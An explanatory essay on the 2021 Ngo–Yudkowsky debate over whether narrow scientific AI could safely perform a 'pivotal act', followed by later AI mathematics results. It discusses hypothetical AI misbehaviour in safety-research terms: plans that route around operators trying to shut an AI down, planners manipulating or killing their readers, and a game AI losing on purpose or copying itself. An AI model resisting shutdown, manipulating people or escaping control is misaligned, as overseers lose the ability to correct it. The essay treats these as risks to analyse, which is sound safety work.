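# Ngo and Yudkowsky on whether narrow scientific AI could perform a pivotal act

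## The 2021 exchange and the question it asked

On 4 October 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued by text chat for most of four hours about how much science an artificial intelligence (AI) could do before it became dangerous. Both worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to learn and reason across domains at least as broadly as a person. Both thought that alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what its developers intend, would be very hard for an arbitrarily capable system. They disagreed about whether someone could get around the hard version of this problem by building an AI that is brilliant at a few kinds of research but not much good at anything else, then using its discoveries to stop anyone from building the dangerous kind. Ngo thought something like this might work, while Yudkowsky expected it to fail.

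### The people and the conversations

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment. He began his career trying to build AGI and switched to safety when he realised how hard such a system might be to control, according to Transformer's *Book Review* of a book he later wrote with Nate Soares. Soares was MIRI's executive director in 2021 and moderated the chat.

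Ngo's background was in machine learning. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and machine learning at Cambridge, then became a research engineer. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) wrote in *Practically-a-book review*, his essay on the first debate, that Ngo was on OpenAI's Futures team. Ngo had also written a report on AGI safety from first principles. A few months later, he discussed the report and the Yudkowsky debates with Filan (2022) in the podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*.

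The chat was one of a series that MIRI published as the "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations". MIRI had set up a server on Discord, a chat service, to debate its disagreements with researchers elsewhere. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Carl Shulman, Rohin Shah and others took part, and a parallel debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would advance kept coming up in Ngo's debate with Yudkowsky. Rob Bensinger names himself as the editor on *2021 MIRI Conversations*, the series page on the forum LessWrong. He edited lightly, fixing typos, moving some messages so that replies followed questions, and removing the names of people who preferred not to appear. The series ended with a log between Shah and Yudkowsky, which opens with summaries of the Ngo debate, and then a public question session.

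Ngo and Yudkowsky's own part of the series ran as follows:

- **5 and 8 September 2021.** The first two conversations, which MIRI published together as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*. Most of the vocabulary comes from here. Written summaries and comments followed until 12 September.
- **14 September.** A third conversation, on AI capability gains, in which Ngo doubted that one of Yudkowsky's central concepts was much use for making predictions.
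- **25 September.** A written statement by Ngo, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, setting out his own position after weeks of probing Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky and others commented in the margins, some of them as late as 4 October.
- **4 October.** The last conversation, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts*, which MIRI posted on 21 February 2022.

The October chat started with whether GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020, was better or worse at science than a person of low intelligence. After a break, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what it would take to invent nanotechnology. They finished on whether governments could control AI the way they had controlled nuclear weapons, with Shulman joining in. Ngo had made his best-known suggestion, that an AI might do the alignment research itself, on 5 September, about 15 minutes into the first conversation.

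The logs don't give Yudkowsky's full case. They record his replies to Ngo, and in a note of 6 November 2021 he asked readers not to report any remark of his as his main idea or key point, because what he says depends heavily on where the other person is stuck. He also declined to explain some of his reasons, because he thought he had specific ideas about how to get to AGI and that publishing them would do harm if they were right. This policy is defensible, but it means that neither Ngo nor a reader can examine part of his argument.

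### Why Yudkowsky thought a pivotal act necessary

A *pivotal act*, as the two men used the phrase, is an action that stops anyone from later destroying the world with advanced AI. LessWrong's reference page defines the term more generally as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later", and illustrates it with a deck of cards. Humanity is dealing through a deck that contains a few aces, which stand for superintelligent AIs. Drawing a red ace means a good outcome, while drawing a black one means the end of everything. A card that slows the dealing by one percent changes nothing important. A card that makes a good outcome one percentage point more likely, up from even odds, would be well worth having but still wouldn't count as pivotal, whereas one that turns the aces from 10% red to 90% red would.

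The bar for a pivotal act is deliberately high. Almost any useful work feeds indirectly into AI safety, so a looser definition would let people call whatever they already wanted to do pivotal. Some confusion remains. A later LessWrong post, *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, suggests that most people had picked the term up from context without reading the definition, many of them around the time MIRI released these conversations. Older usage also counted catastrophes as "pivotal", and the word settled on good events only in late 2021.

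Yudkowsky gave his reason for thinking such an act necessary near the start of the 5 September conversation. Laid out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody builds AGI, and it becomes possible to scale it up to dangerously superhuman levels. In the best case, where a lot of other social difficulties have somehow gone away, only a very few actors have it for a period of three months to two years. Those few can decide not to scale it to the point where it destroys the world.
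2. After that, too many actors have the code. One of them turns it up too far.
3. Restraint by the first few therefore only buys time. Before the period runs out, somebody has to do something that prevents the second step.
4. Unaided humans don't seem able to do any such thing. If they could, they could go and do it now. So whoever has the first AGI must use it for the act, and must have aligned it well enough that it does this one job without killing everybody.

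The three months and the two years are Yudkowsky's guesses, and he didn't explain how he reached them. They describe how long a lead would last in the good case, not when AGI will arrive. Later in the same conversation, he said he expected less than five years between AI at roughly human level and AI that destroys the world if someone cranks it up.

The fourth step seems the most open to challenge, because it uses what people can manage today to predict what they could manage later, when the danger might be much more visible and their tools much better. Ngo made a similar complaint on 5 September, when he said that the pivotal act framing "builds in doom by default". Anyone who assumes that the world ends unless someone takes a single drastic action will give little credit to gradual improvements in policy and safety. He agreed to work within the framing anyway, partly because his own views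 about the geopolitics weren't very specific.

Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act was to "melt all GPUs" (graphics processing units), the chips on which companies train most AI models. In the example, an AI designs self-replicating, molecule-sized machines that spread through the open air, destroy every GPU on Earth, and do nothing else.

He said explicitly that this was not his plan. He used it as an example because it seemed to him to have about the right level of power, and because it was about as far outside the range of politically acceptable ideas as any act that would actually work. It would be a poor plan because machines in the open world run into endless complications, which would make the alignment work far greater than for other acts. He had a different act in mind that would be easier to align, but he did not name it. With the GPU example, he could truthfully tell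 anyone who was outraged that he didn't intend to do it.

The problem with arguing this way is that the stand-in, rather than the real act, determines how capable the AI has to be. A reader who doubts that the real act needs anything like nanotechnology has no way to check. Yudkowsky did say he hoped humanity could survive by running a superintelligence only in the regime of "engineering nanosystems", which he considered lethally dangerous but less so than the alternatives. This at least suggests that the act he had in mind was not modest.

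### Narrow AI, agency and consequentialism

*Narrow AI* is AI whose abilities are limited to one domain or a few. A chess program on a phone can beat almost anyone, but it can only play chess. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was the most important example in 2021 because it had solved a serious scientific problem but could do little else.

Ngo thought narrow systems could do without what he called *agency*, which he defined roughly as large-scale motivations together with the ability to pursue them over long periods. He contrasted running a company, which takes long-term memory, motivation and coherence over years, with proving a theorem, which he thought was much more a matter of recognising patterns. He thought GPT-3 supported the idea that these abilities can exist separately, since it had a lot of knowledge and some ability to reason but became incoherent when it ran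 for long.

Yudkowsky talked instead about *consequentialism*, by which he meant searching over possible actions or plans and selecting those whose predicted results score highly, not the ethical theory. One example in the September log is a cat, whose muscles end up making movements that catch the mouse wherever it runs. If the outcome stays the same while the surroundings vary, something must be steering the movements according to their results. This doesn't require the cat to think about plans. On Yudkowsky's account, a cat has only bits and pieces of consequentialism, which evolution and its own past failures have put there, whereas humans also search through imagined plans. He saw this as part of why humans have spaceships and cats do not.

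The terms "agency" and "consequentialism" apply to overlapping but different sets of systems. An AI that writes excellent plans for hypothetical situations but never carries one out may have very little agency by Ngo's definition, since it isn't pursuing a goal. It still involves plenty of consequentialism in Yudkowsky's sense, because someone or something selected the plan for its results, and the plan would still work if a person followed it. Over much of the September debate, the two men discover that Ngo locates the danger in what a system is trying to do, while Yudkowsky locates it in the difficulty of the work.

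The terms *shallow* and *deep* also recur in the October log. Yudkowsky called GPT-3's thinking shallow because it recombined a huge number of memorised patterns. Deep cognition, in his sense, forms new concepts and plans that hold up in unfamiliar domains. Ngo partly agreed about GPT-3 but thought that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuum, so there need not be a sharp line for an AI to cross.

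### Two questions, and two cruxes

The October dispute divides into two questions. Can an AI do the science that a pivotal act requires without the kind of general planning that would make it dangerous? And would such an AI's results be enough to end the danger?

The plan needs an AI that is both safe and capable enough to perform a pivotal act, and it's easy to meet either requirement alone. The LessWrong page on pivotal acts gives the example of a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, which is a perfectly safe AI but no help. A superintelligence would surely be capable enough, but nobody knows how to make it safe. The two requirements are also linked, because a shallower AI can perform a less demanding pivotal act.

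Ngo expected AIs to become superhuman at theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of scientific research while still far from able to take over the world. He thought their results might be enough, particularly if governments responded more seriously as the danger became concrete, but he was less confident of this and had no worked-out plan.

Yudkowsky was willing to believe that an AI would prove the Riemann Hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics, before the world ended. But he thought that, in practice, science on the level of inventing nanotechnology would come from systems already deep enough to be dangerous. He thought the safer systems would make some people very rich but leave everyone else just as able to build the AI that kills them.

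Soares had been trying to locate the disagreement for a month. In notes dated 12 September, he suspected that most of it was about how far shallow systems could get, rather than which acts would be pivotal. Halfway through the October chat, he again pointed to "how useful will the 'shallow' stuff get before dangerous things happen". In his closing note, posted at 19:19 after the other two had stopped, he gave the two issues equal weight as "two big cruxes", meaning points on which changing one's mind would change the larger conclusion.

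The first crux, as Soares put it, is whether "deep generality" is a good concept. He meant in particular whether acquiring it quickly takes an AI from "nonscary" to "scary", and whether the systems people build will acquire it before systems without it have ended the acute risk period. The *acute risk period* is the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents it. The second crux is how easy it would be to end that period, for example through politics or with nonscary AI alone.

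Soares wanted to keep working on the first. He suspected that the second was on hold until Ngo thought through governance strategies. Ngo had likewise said before leaving that his next step was probably to come up with some concrete plans he was excited about, which he expected to take "quite a long time".

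## Can an AI do deep science without dangerous planning?

### Ngo's case for narrow science

Ngo based his optimism on the record of AI up to 2021. In his September statement, he wrote that people once saw chess as the pinnacle of human reasoning, but then a narrow program mastered it. Go needed more flexible learning, but the programs that beat the best human players could still only play Go. Narrow programs also succeeded at the video games StarCraft and Dota, and at protein folding. Each problem needed far less generality than people had expected, and Ngo thought the same would be true of many kinds of scientific research.

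Ngo explained this by the continuum he saw between memorising patterns and general intelligence. To memorise more and more patterns, a network has to start representing them abstractly and working out some parts of a pattern from others. If the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds up a model of the world. Ngo admitted that he only came round to this view after seeing the GPT models. Yudkowsky agreed with this description but replied that GPT-like designs might still stall before they generalised as well as people do, just as earlier designs had stalled on deeper patterns. This seems right, because a particular method could stall even if the path from memorising to understanding is smooth.

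The jump from chimpanzees to humans looks like evidence for a sharp transition, so Ngo also had to explain it. He thought the brains were too similar, and the time since the split too short, for a big change in the underlying algorithms. He attributed the jump to humans' larger brains, some small adaptations for learning from each other, and a rich culture to learn from. An AI learns from human culture from the start, so it has no such jump ahead of it. He then imagined a species with only a chimp's general intelligence, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimps are to physical survival, and claimed it would be superhuman at science. When they returned to this in October, Yudkowsky said he found such a creature hard to visualise and didn't expect one by default. Intuitions about it probably can't settle much, as Ngo more or less said himself.

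Ngo's argument from what evolution selected for seems stronger. Human ancestors had to act constantly to survive, and they lived in groups that rewarded seeking power. The genome is also too small to pass on what parents know, so every child has to learn about the world afresh, which favours minds that can pursue goals in unfamiliar settings. Developers who train a network on mathematics or scientific questions apply much less of this pressure. Ngo concluded that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be significantly easier to build than one that good at taking over the world. He later made the same point to Filan in terms of comparative advantage. Humans are specialised for expanding into new areas, gathering resources and fighting, so AIs may overtake them at mathematics and economics before they overtake them at seeking power.

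Yudkowsky agreed that this was literally true in a broad sense, but said Ngo would overestimate how far the science could go on its own until he knew what the two abilities have in common. He also cited the mathematician John von Neumann, whose achievements came from a mind that was not hyper-specialised and that also formed political opinions.

Ngo had two further reasons for hope. People can fill the gaps that narrow systems leave, so no single AI has to do all the work. Evolution never produced a spinning wheel, which a human engineer can easily make, and with a little human help, animals might have evolved very differently.

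Ngo's other reason was that discovery depends mostly on flashes of insight, and that the pattern-matching behind these insights has little to do with their consequences in the world. He compared it to a coach and a player. The coach decides what to practise, but the player acts almost entirely on intuition during the game. Yudkowsky replied that this was false, because insights come to people who were looking in nonrandom places, using intuitions that past successes and failures had trained. That is probably true of human scientists, but it doesn't show that the AI has to do all the directing itself, since a human coach could do some of it.

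### Red cars, blue cars and lasers

In his first conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky compared the whole problem to building a self-driving car. He said that nobody can easily build a system that drives red cars very well but is nowhere near able to drive blue ones. Developers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't keep it from acquiring the ability, because the two tasks have too much in common.

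He thought the same holds for difficult problems in general. A hard problem breaks into many subproblems, and a training process will often find one set of overlapping patterns that handles all of them before it finds a separate solution for each. His evidence was again human evolution. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced brains that could build nuclear power plants, even though running such plants never helped our ancestors have more children.

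The car analogy is weak because everyone already knows paint doesn't affect driving, whereas Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether designing molecules and manipulating people differ as little as red and blue cars. Yudkowsky argued that people who don't know the machinery behind two abilities will think them more separable than they are. Ngo answered that ignorance also makes people lump abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, giving the example of someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears and so would assume that any sentient being must both see and hear. Ignorance therefore gives no general reason to lean either way. Settling the question would require details of the machinery, which Yudkowsky was unwilling to publish.

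He also replied that the danger comes from the work someone wants done, regardless of what does it. Soares tried to clarify this by extending Yudkowsky's image of photons in a laser all pointing the same way. Most plans for changing the world fail because their parts work against each other. For example, one part might trade five oranges for two apples, and another might trade the two apples back for four oranges. A plan that reliably reaches a distant goal has parts that work together and ways to notice and get around obstacles, as if the laser could refocus in fog and correct for stray mirrors.

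A plan that corrects for interference would also correct for people who try to shut the AI down or redirect it. The developers need a plan that corrects for every kind of interference except their own. On this argument, a sufficiently effective plan is dangerous even if its author has no goals, because a plan can be effective whatever its target is.

Yudkowsky was making these claims about the first systems that gradient descent would find, not about what is possible in principle. (Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to improve its score.) He said that his model of intelligence ruled out very little, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future one could build a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5. Safer designs may exist, but he expected somebody to destroy the world with an easier one before anyone had mastered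 them.

Ngo's general complaint was that Yudkowsky trusted one abstraction, consequentialism, too much. In their third conversation, they compared it with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better at making itself better. Yudkowsky had argued about self-improvement at length in 2008, and then deep learning produced powerful systems without it. Ngo thought consequentialism might likewise describe extreme systems correctly but leave out much of what matters before anyone builds one. He asked for successful advance predictions from the theory. Yudkowsky replied that its predictions are so basic that people take them for common sense. For example, people will look for ways around a regulation that stops them from making money. He added that he had only ever used self-improvement to explain how a capable AI would get much further, and that this argument still stood.

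His examples support the theory as an account of things that want something, but they don't show how much of science requires wanting something.

Yudkowsky's own account of game-playing AI allows that a strong search can be harmless if it covers a small enough world. In a follow-up chat, Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed which machines count as consequentialist. A blender that blends apples well doesn't count, but one that climbed off the counter, broke into the fridge and fetched apples, in several different kitchens, would be partly consequentialist. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, also has this property because it searches hard for winning moves, but only over positions on a board. It would be frightening if it started losing on purpose to lure people into more games, or copied itself onto other computers to play more, but it does neither. For scientific AI, the open question is how large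 a world the search would have to cover.

### From theorem proving to active science

Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed this question on 5 September, starting with pure mathematics. Yudkowsky pointed out that even mathematics involves goals, since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. But he thought a search procedure like that of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, might provide the direction while a network like GPT-3 recognised the patterns, and that the search might be powerful enough without examining itself. In that case, he thought, it would be plausible, and much easier, to build a superhuman theorem prover that was not agentic.

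He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a computer-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. In that world, he would try to build a shallow mind that learned to prove theorems by playing against itself. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his model ruled it out.

The next step up is an AI that analyses data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and infer what caused the data, which a theorem prover never does. People also have to understand and judge its conclusions, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. But the AI had no influence on the observations, so the task doesn't require it to choose actions. Yudkowsky called this "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". He warned that training might still produce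 an active scientist inside the system if that were a simple way to do the job.

Active science also involves designing experiments, which requires the AI to search for a setup whose results will differ depending on which hypothesis is true, and to estimate how useful the answer would be. That search is already consequentialism in Yudkowsky's sense.

Ngo agreed that these tasks differ, but thought the difference was one of degree. He said that an AI can model a lot of the world or a little, and that a good scientist needs far less influence over events than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount mattered less than the facilities needed to produce it. In the sixteenth century, he argued, making one mRNA vaccine would not have been much easier than making a hundred million.

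Ngo then described an AI that could run experiments for hours or days but lost track of what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to have long-term memory. Yudkowsky said that limiting an AI's attention span was one tactic he would use, though he didn't think all such tactics together would make the problem safe. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text), worked on stretches of about 4,000, which shows that skills can extend well beyond the range they were trained on.

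The point about experiments seems correct, but it doesn't show that the planning involved is dangerous. An AI that chooses the next measurement from a fixed menu of laboratory instruments is planning roughly as AlphaGo does. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this when he described a system that reasons about causes in a single preprogrammed domain, kept separate from the rest of its thinking. He replied that he knew of no pivotal act for which such a system would be enough, an objection that concerns what the system could achieve rather than how it thinks.

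### The planner that only solves hypothetical problems

On 8 September, Ngo suggested an AI that writes plans down for people to read and never carries them out. Yudkowsky asked how this would make the AI safer. If a superintelligence designs a nanomachine, having a person retype the DNA sequence into an email to a laboratory is not obviously safer than letting the AI send it directly.

In Ngo's second version, someone describes a hypothetical situation, and the AI works out what would achieve a given goal in it. Ngo later said that such an AI does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist, because it isn't trying to achieve anything in its actual situation.

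Yudkowsky accepted that this described a possible system, and one that would be somewhat safer. He made three objections:

- Training on hypothetical problems might not produce a system that cares only about hypothetical problems, just as natural selection for having offspring didn't produce people who care only about having offspring.
- A plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in the hypothetical situation might do the same to its readers in the real one.
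- Anyone could describe the actual world to the planner as its next hypothetical. It would then be the dangerous system, with no change to its insides.

The last objection is partly about misuse. It shows that the planner has the ability and that an operator could switch it from safe to dangerous use with one decision, but not that the planner would ever make that decision itself. Ngo's distinction therefore still holds, but it matters less than it first appears, because a plan for an imaginary world is of little use. For the planner to do useful work, people have to ask it about the real world, or about something so close that the difference hardly matters.

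Ngo then asked whether developers could train the planner to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanomachines and spending 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. He said the fraction would have to be so small that the system never completed a thought about killing them.

That is a fair answer to the numbers, but Ngo was using them to ask whether training can separate the two kinds of thinking at all. He proposed measuring how much more reward the AI gets from starting to model humans than from getting better at engineering. If the answer is close to zero, the AI has little incentive in training to learn about humans. Yudkowsky returned to the example of handaxes and nuclear power, in which the ability appeared without being rewarded. Ngo thought this had happened only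 because each human generation has to learn its goals anew, and they left the point there. Ngo also suggested letting the planner output only short, high-level plans. Yudkowsky replied that a short plan is safe if it was easy to think of, but then people could have thought of it themselves.

### Inventing nanotechnology

In October, Ngo asked what an AI would have to think in order to invent nanotechnology. Yudkowsky gave an unusually specific answer, though he hoped it was too vague to help AI developers. He said the AI would have to throw away generalisations that had governed its earlier answers, and even its earlier questions. It would have to invent new ways to represent the problem, work out which questions to ask, and plan how to answer them. It would have to do this in unfamiliar domains where nobody could train it directly, because simulating a billion examples would take too many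 resources. He asked why an AI that could do all this wouldn't notice that the world contains humans, or notice itself.

Ngo tried comparing nanotechnology with cars, which have thousands of parts with specific functions, and whose early builders didn't need much deep theory. Yudkowsky replied that steam engines didn't work until people had the mathematics of heat. Ngo didn't contest this, but the history supports him more than he realised. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines. Tinkering can get some way ahead of theory, at least where each attempt takes little time and money.

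They agreed more about AlphaFold. Ngo suggested that it does only a very small part of the work, because it can't generate new abstract concepts, and Yudkowsky added that it couldn't use such concepts if it had them. In September, Yudkowsky had said that if nanotechnology posed no challenges different in kind from protein folding, people could perhaps build it safely with an "AlphaFold 3", then an imaginary successor. He didn't believe this, but he thought one of the more plausible miracles was a shallow system that designed nanomachines without ever learning enough to see the big picture.

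Ngo expected people to find cleverer ways of combining narrow systems, such as training one to provide the data another lacks. Yudkowsky replied that this is circular. Real tests are expensive, simulations would take an infeasible amount of computation, and if there are too few samples to train the first AI, there are too few to train an AI that generates samples. His argument holds if the scarce data are the only relevant data, but not if a more easily obtained source carries much of the same information, as the rules of Go do for a program that plays against itself. Neither of them tried to answer the empirical question of how much of nanotechnology has such a source.

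Ngo said he found the argument fairly persuasive. Thinking about nanotechnology made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sharp jump in ability. It also made him expect AGI to take longer, which would leave more time to do interesting things with narrow AI. He wasn't sure how much of his shift came from the feeling that intelligence is magic, which is hard to avoid when nobody knows how a discovery works.

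Yudkowsky thought current methods could produce more shallow thinking than the world had ever seen. He couldn't absolutely rule out an AI scientist that has 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, though he would be very surprised to see one.

By March 2022 the gap had narrowed further. Ngo told Filan that he agreed with Yudkowsky that, in the extreme case, a very capable AI reasons about everything as a means to its goals, and it becomes increasingly unnatural for it to make an exception for humans. He still doubted that this holds for systems only somewhat better than people at research. Filan objected that useful safety research already needs both good means-ends reasoning and an understanding of humans, which may be all that manipulation needs. Ngo accepted this as a reason not to tell an AI to solve alignment unsupervised, and put his hopes in better supervision.

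### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his colleagues later proposed a more specific version of Ngo's idea. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they describe a "Scientist AI" that explains the world from observations and takes no actions in it. One part generates theories that could account for the data, the other uses those theories to answer questions, and both estimate their uncertainty. The paper proposes using the system to speed up research, including research on AI safety, and as a guardrail on AI agents that estimates whether an action would cause harm.

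This resembles the AI in Ngo's written case that was trained only to answer questions. Ngo thought getting such an AI to act well in the world would be nearly as hard as teaching science to chimps. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher who commented on a draft, found this unintuitive, because predicting the world and influencing it may have much more in common than chimp society and science do. Yudkowsky replied that a planner or a question-answering AI becomes an agent as soon as someone adds a switch that routes its outputs to a motor.

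Scientist AI partly answers the hypothetical-planner objection. If training rewards only accurate probabilities, the system gets no reward for choosing an answer based on its effect on the reader. That is better than training a planner on human approval, which can reward manipulation. But the system would still learn a great deal about people from its data, and whether gradient descent would really produce something that only predicts is the same question about defaults that Yudkowsky raised in 2021.

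The Scientist AI design does less to reduce the danger in the plans themselves. Suppose a researcher wants a working nanomachine. They can ask for the probability that a given nanomachine design works, but then somebody has to search through the designs. If a program does the searching and uses Scientist AI to score each candidate, the two together are a planner. The researcher can instead ask what the nanomachine design probably looks like, given that it works. This closely resembles a thought experiment Yudkowsky used in September, about a machine that picks out futures in which some result has occurred and takes whatever actions led there. He used it to show that something with no mind or motives can still output a lethal plan.

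Using the system as a guardrail avoids most of this, because it then only judges actions that someone else has proposed. But the people or AIs proposing them still have to do the hard part of the science.

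## What AI has since done in mathematics and science

Ngo said in October 2021 that it was hard to find tests on which he and Yudkowsky would make opposite predictions. They still made a fair number of forecasts, some carefully and some in passing, and the events of the next five years provide evidence about most of them.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Ngo's most carefully built forecast came near the start of the October chat, as an argument in three steps:

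1. AIs will be better at scientific research than a "village idiot" before anyone builds AGI.
2. A village idiot still has the core of general intelligence that, on Yudkowsky's account, chimpanzees lack.
3. Village idiots and Einsteins have very similar brains. It would be surprising if the research ability of narrow AI ran out exactly in the small gap between them.

If all three steps hold, narrow AI that surpasses the village idiot should go on to surpass Einstein. The third step is based on Yudkowsky's usual view that the distance between the two is very small on the scale of possible minds.

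Yudkowsky rejected the first step. He suspected that what gradient descent can achieve without much general intelligence tops out somewhere below the level of a village idiot. Ngo called this a strong prediction. Yudkowsky conceded that the gap was a little wider than he used to think, because AlphaGo and its successors took a couple of years to go from professional strength to beating everyone, even with a method that scaled.

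Ngo and Yudkowsky then spent half an hour on whether GPT-3 had already passed the first step. Yudkowsky worried that "village idiot" suggests a damaged mind with parts missing, so Ngo switched to a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was far below that level. He considered it better read, but thought that such a person, given money and training in one narrow area, would learn to write better nonsense about that area than GPT-3 could.

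Ngo proposed giving a person an economics textbook for a month, then asking both the person and GPT-3 what inflation is and what happens to it when the government prints money. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks, and that a fair comparison would have the person read 1,000 Reddit arguments about inflation and practise producing more. He also thought remixing sentences about economics was about as relevant to scientific talent as a calculator's arithmetic. Even a later GPT that could hold its own against an economics professor wouldn't impress him if it had read all its points elsewhere.

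The first step is weak because people at the 10th percentile don't do scientific research. Ngo himself said they were very unlikely to contribute to it. An AI can therefore beat them without doing any real science, so beating them is little evidence that it will go on to beat Einstein. The threshold for doing science at all may well lie inside the human range. Yudkowsky thought it did, since a species that could do science with less intelligence would have developed it at that lower level. Ngo thought humans were barely capable of civilisation, and that modern science demands more intelligence than the inventions that got civilisation started. On either view, an important threshold lies between the village idiot and Einstein, so an AI stalling there would be less of a coincidence than Ngo's third step implies.

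### The other forecasts of 2021

The rest are scattered through the September and October logs:

- **Mathematics.** Ngo's advance prediction was that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", though he expected it to need new techniques. Yudkowsky also sensed that mathematics was shallower than science, but perhaps not as shallow as Go.
- **Riemann and nanomachinery.** When Ngo and Yudkowsky exchanged comments on Ngo's written case, Yudkowsky was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. He was not fine with one designing nanomachinery for factories that proteins would build. He thought it no coincidence that only the second has a path to a pivotal act.
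- **More layers.** In their first conversation, Yudkowsky suspected that enlarging the GPT design would not by itself produce a GPT-6 that was a true AGI.
- **More computing power per problem.** Yudkowsky expected AI to improve faster than human brains had, partly because people could just run more of it. Ngo objected that it was hard to make a trained network use more computation on a problem. Yudkowsky replied that this limitation was a reason to expect better designs, plausibly before general intelligence became practical.
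- **Scientific papers.** Yudkowsky imagined a headline about GPT-4 writing reasonable science papers that were actually correct, and was pretty sure this wouldn't happen. For GPT-5, which he pictured as GPT-3 with more layers and more training, his answer was still "largely nope".

Yudkowsky then considered whether people five years later might use shallow AI in any way at all to write such papers. He was less sure about this, but thought that if it happened, the system would probably have learned enough shallow things to add up to something deep. He said much the same about Ngo's suggestion that someone might train an AI on scientific papers until it produced credible hypotheses about nanotechnology. This might happen, he thought, but it would probably mean the training had gone "beyond the point of safe shallowness".

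### The mathematical record

"Largely nope" looks about right for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a language model first resolved a somewhat famous open problem in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. OpenAI announced ten more results on 1 August. In September it solved the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, one of the Millennium prize problems that mathematicians chose in 2000.

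On 6 October 2026, about five years after the October chat, OpenAI posted more than 700 mathematical manuscripts at once. Williams counts 706 significant results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, gives 377, apparently because Torres counted problems rather than papers. Three more results followed on 26 October.

The Riemann hypothesis was proved on 20 November. It concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians define by extending the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to complex values of s. The hypothesis states that every zero of this function has real part exactly 1/2, except those at the negative even numbers. It follows that the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be, so the best standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by at most about √x, up to a logarithmic factor.

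Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted every step.

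Almost nobody expected the proof to come in 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a date in the 2040s as recently as July, and 2035 the week before the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about 2050. Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky had given a date. Yudkowsky had predicted that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would come before the end of the world and that nanomachinery would not, which is consistent with events so far.

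### How much the mathematicians did

The amount of human direction varied widely. The journalist Konstantin Kakaes, whose article Torres summarises, contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. In his *Quanta Magazine* column, *Transformation*, Kakaes treats the Riemann result as the exception among recent AI results because it seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it.

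Alpöge's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, gives some idea of who did what. Mathematicians long ago proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, bounds the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a function that vanishes several times at each of them. If the function has degree d and vanishes m times at each of N solutions, then mN can't exceed d, so a large m forces N to be small. This method is hard to adapt to whole numbers because vanishing several times is a condition on derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

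Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a toy version of the problem, and he steered the work to a similar setting. This led him and Claude to try a chain of "theta lifts", which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Each lift does part of what repeated vanishing does in Stepanov's method. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, and Alpöge expected this one line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He counted tens of such moments and wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end.

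This looks a lot like Ngo's analogy of a coach and a player, because a person chose the direction and a machine supplied many of the insights. The October results weaken the comparison, though, because on most of those problems the person did little beyond stating the question.

It is harder to say whether the mathematics is shallow. Some evidence fits Ngo's forecast. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted by Kakaes, sees it as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In 2021 Yudkowsky had thought it possible that the ABC conjecture could be proved in a similar way, with a vast memory and a deep search making up for a lack of abstraction. But a chain of √X theta lifts sounds more like a new concept than a recombination of existing ones. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like the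 Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect the solution to need a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between existing areas.

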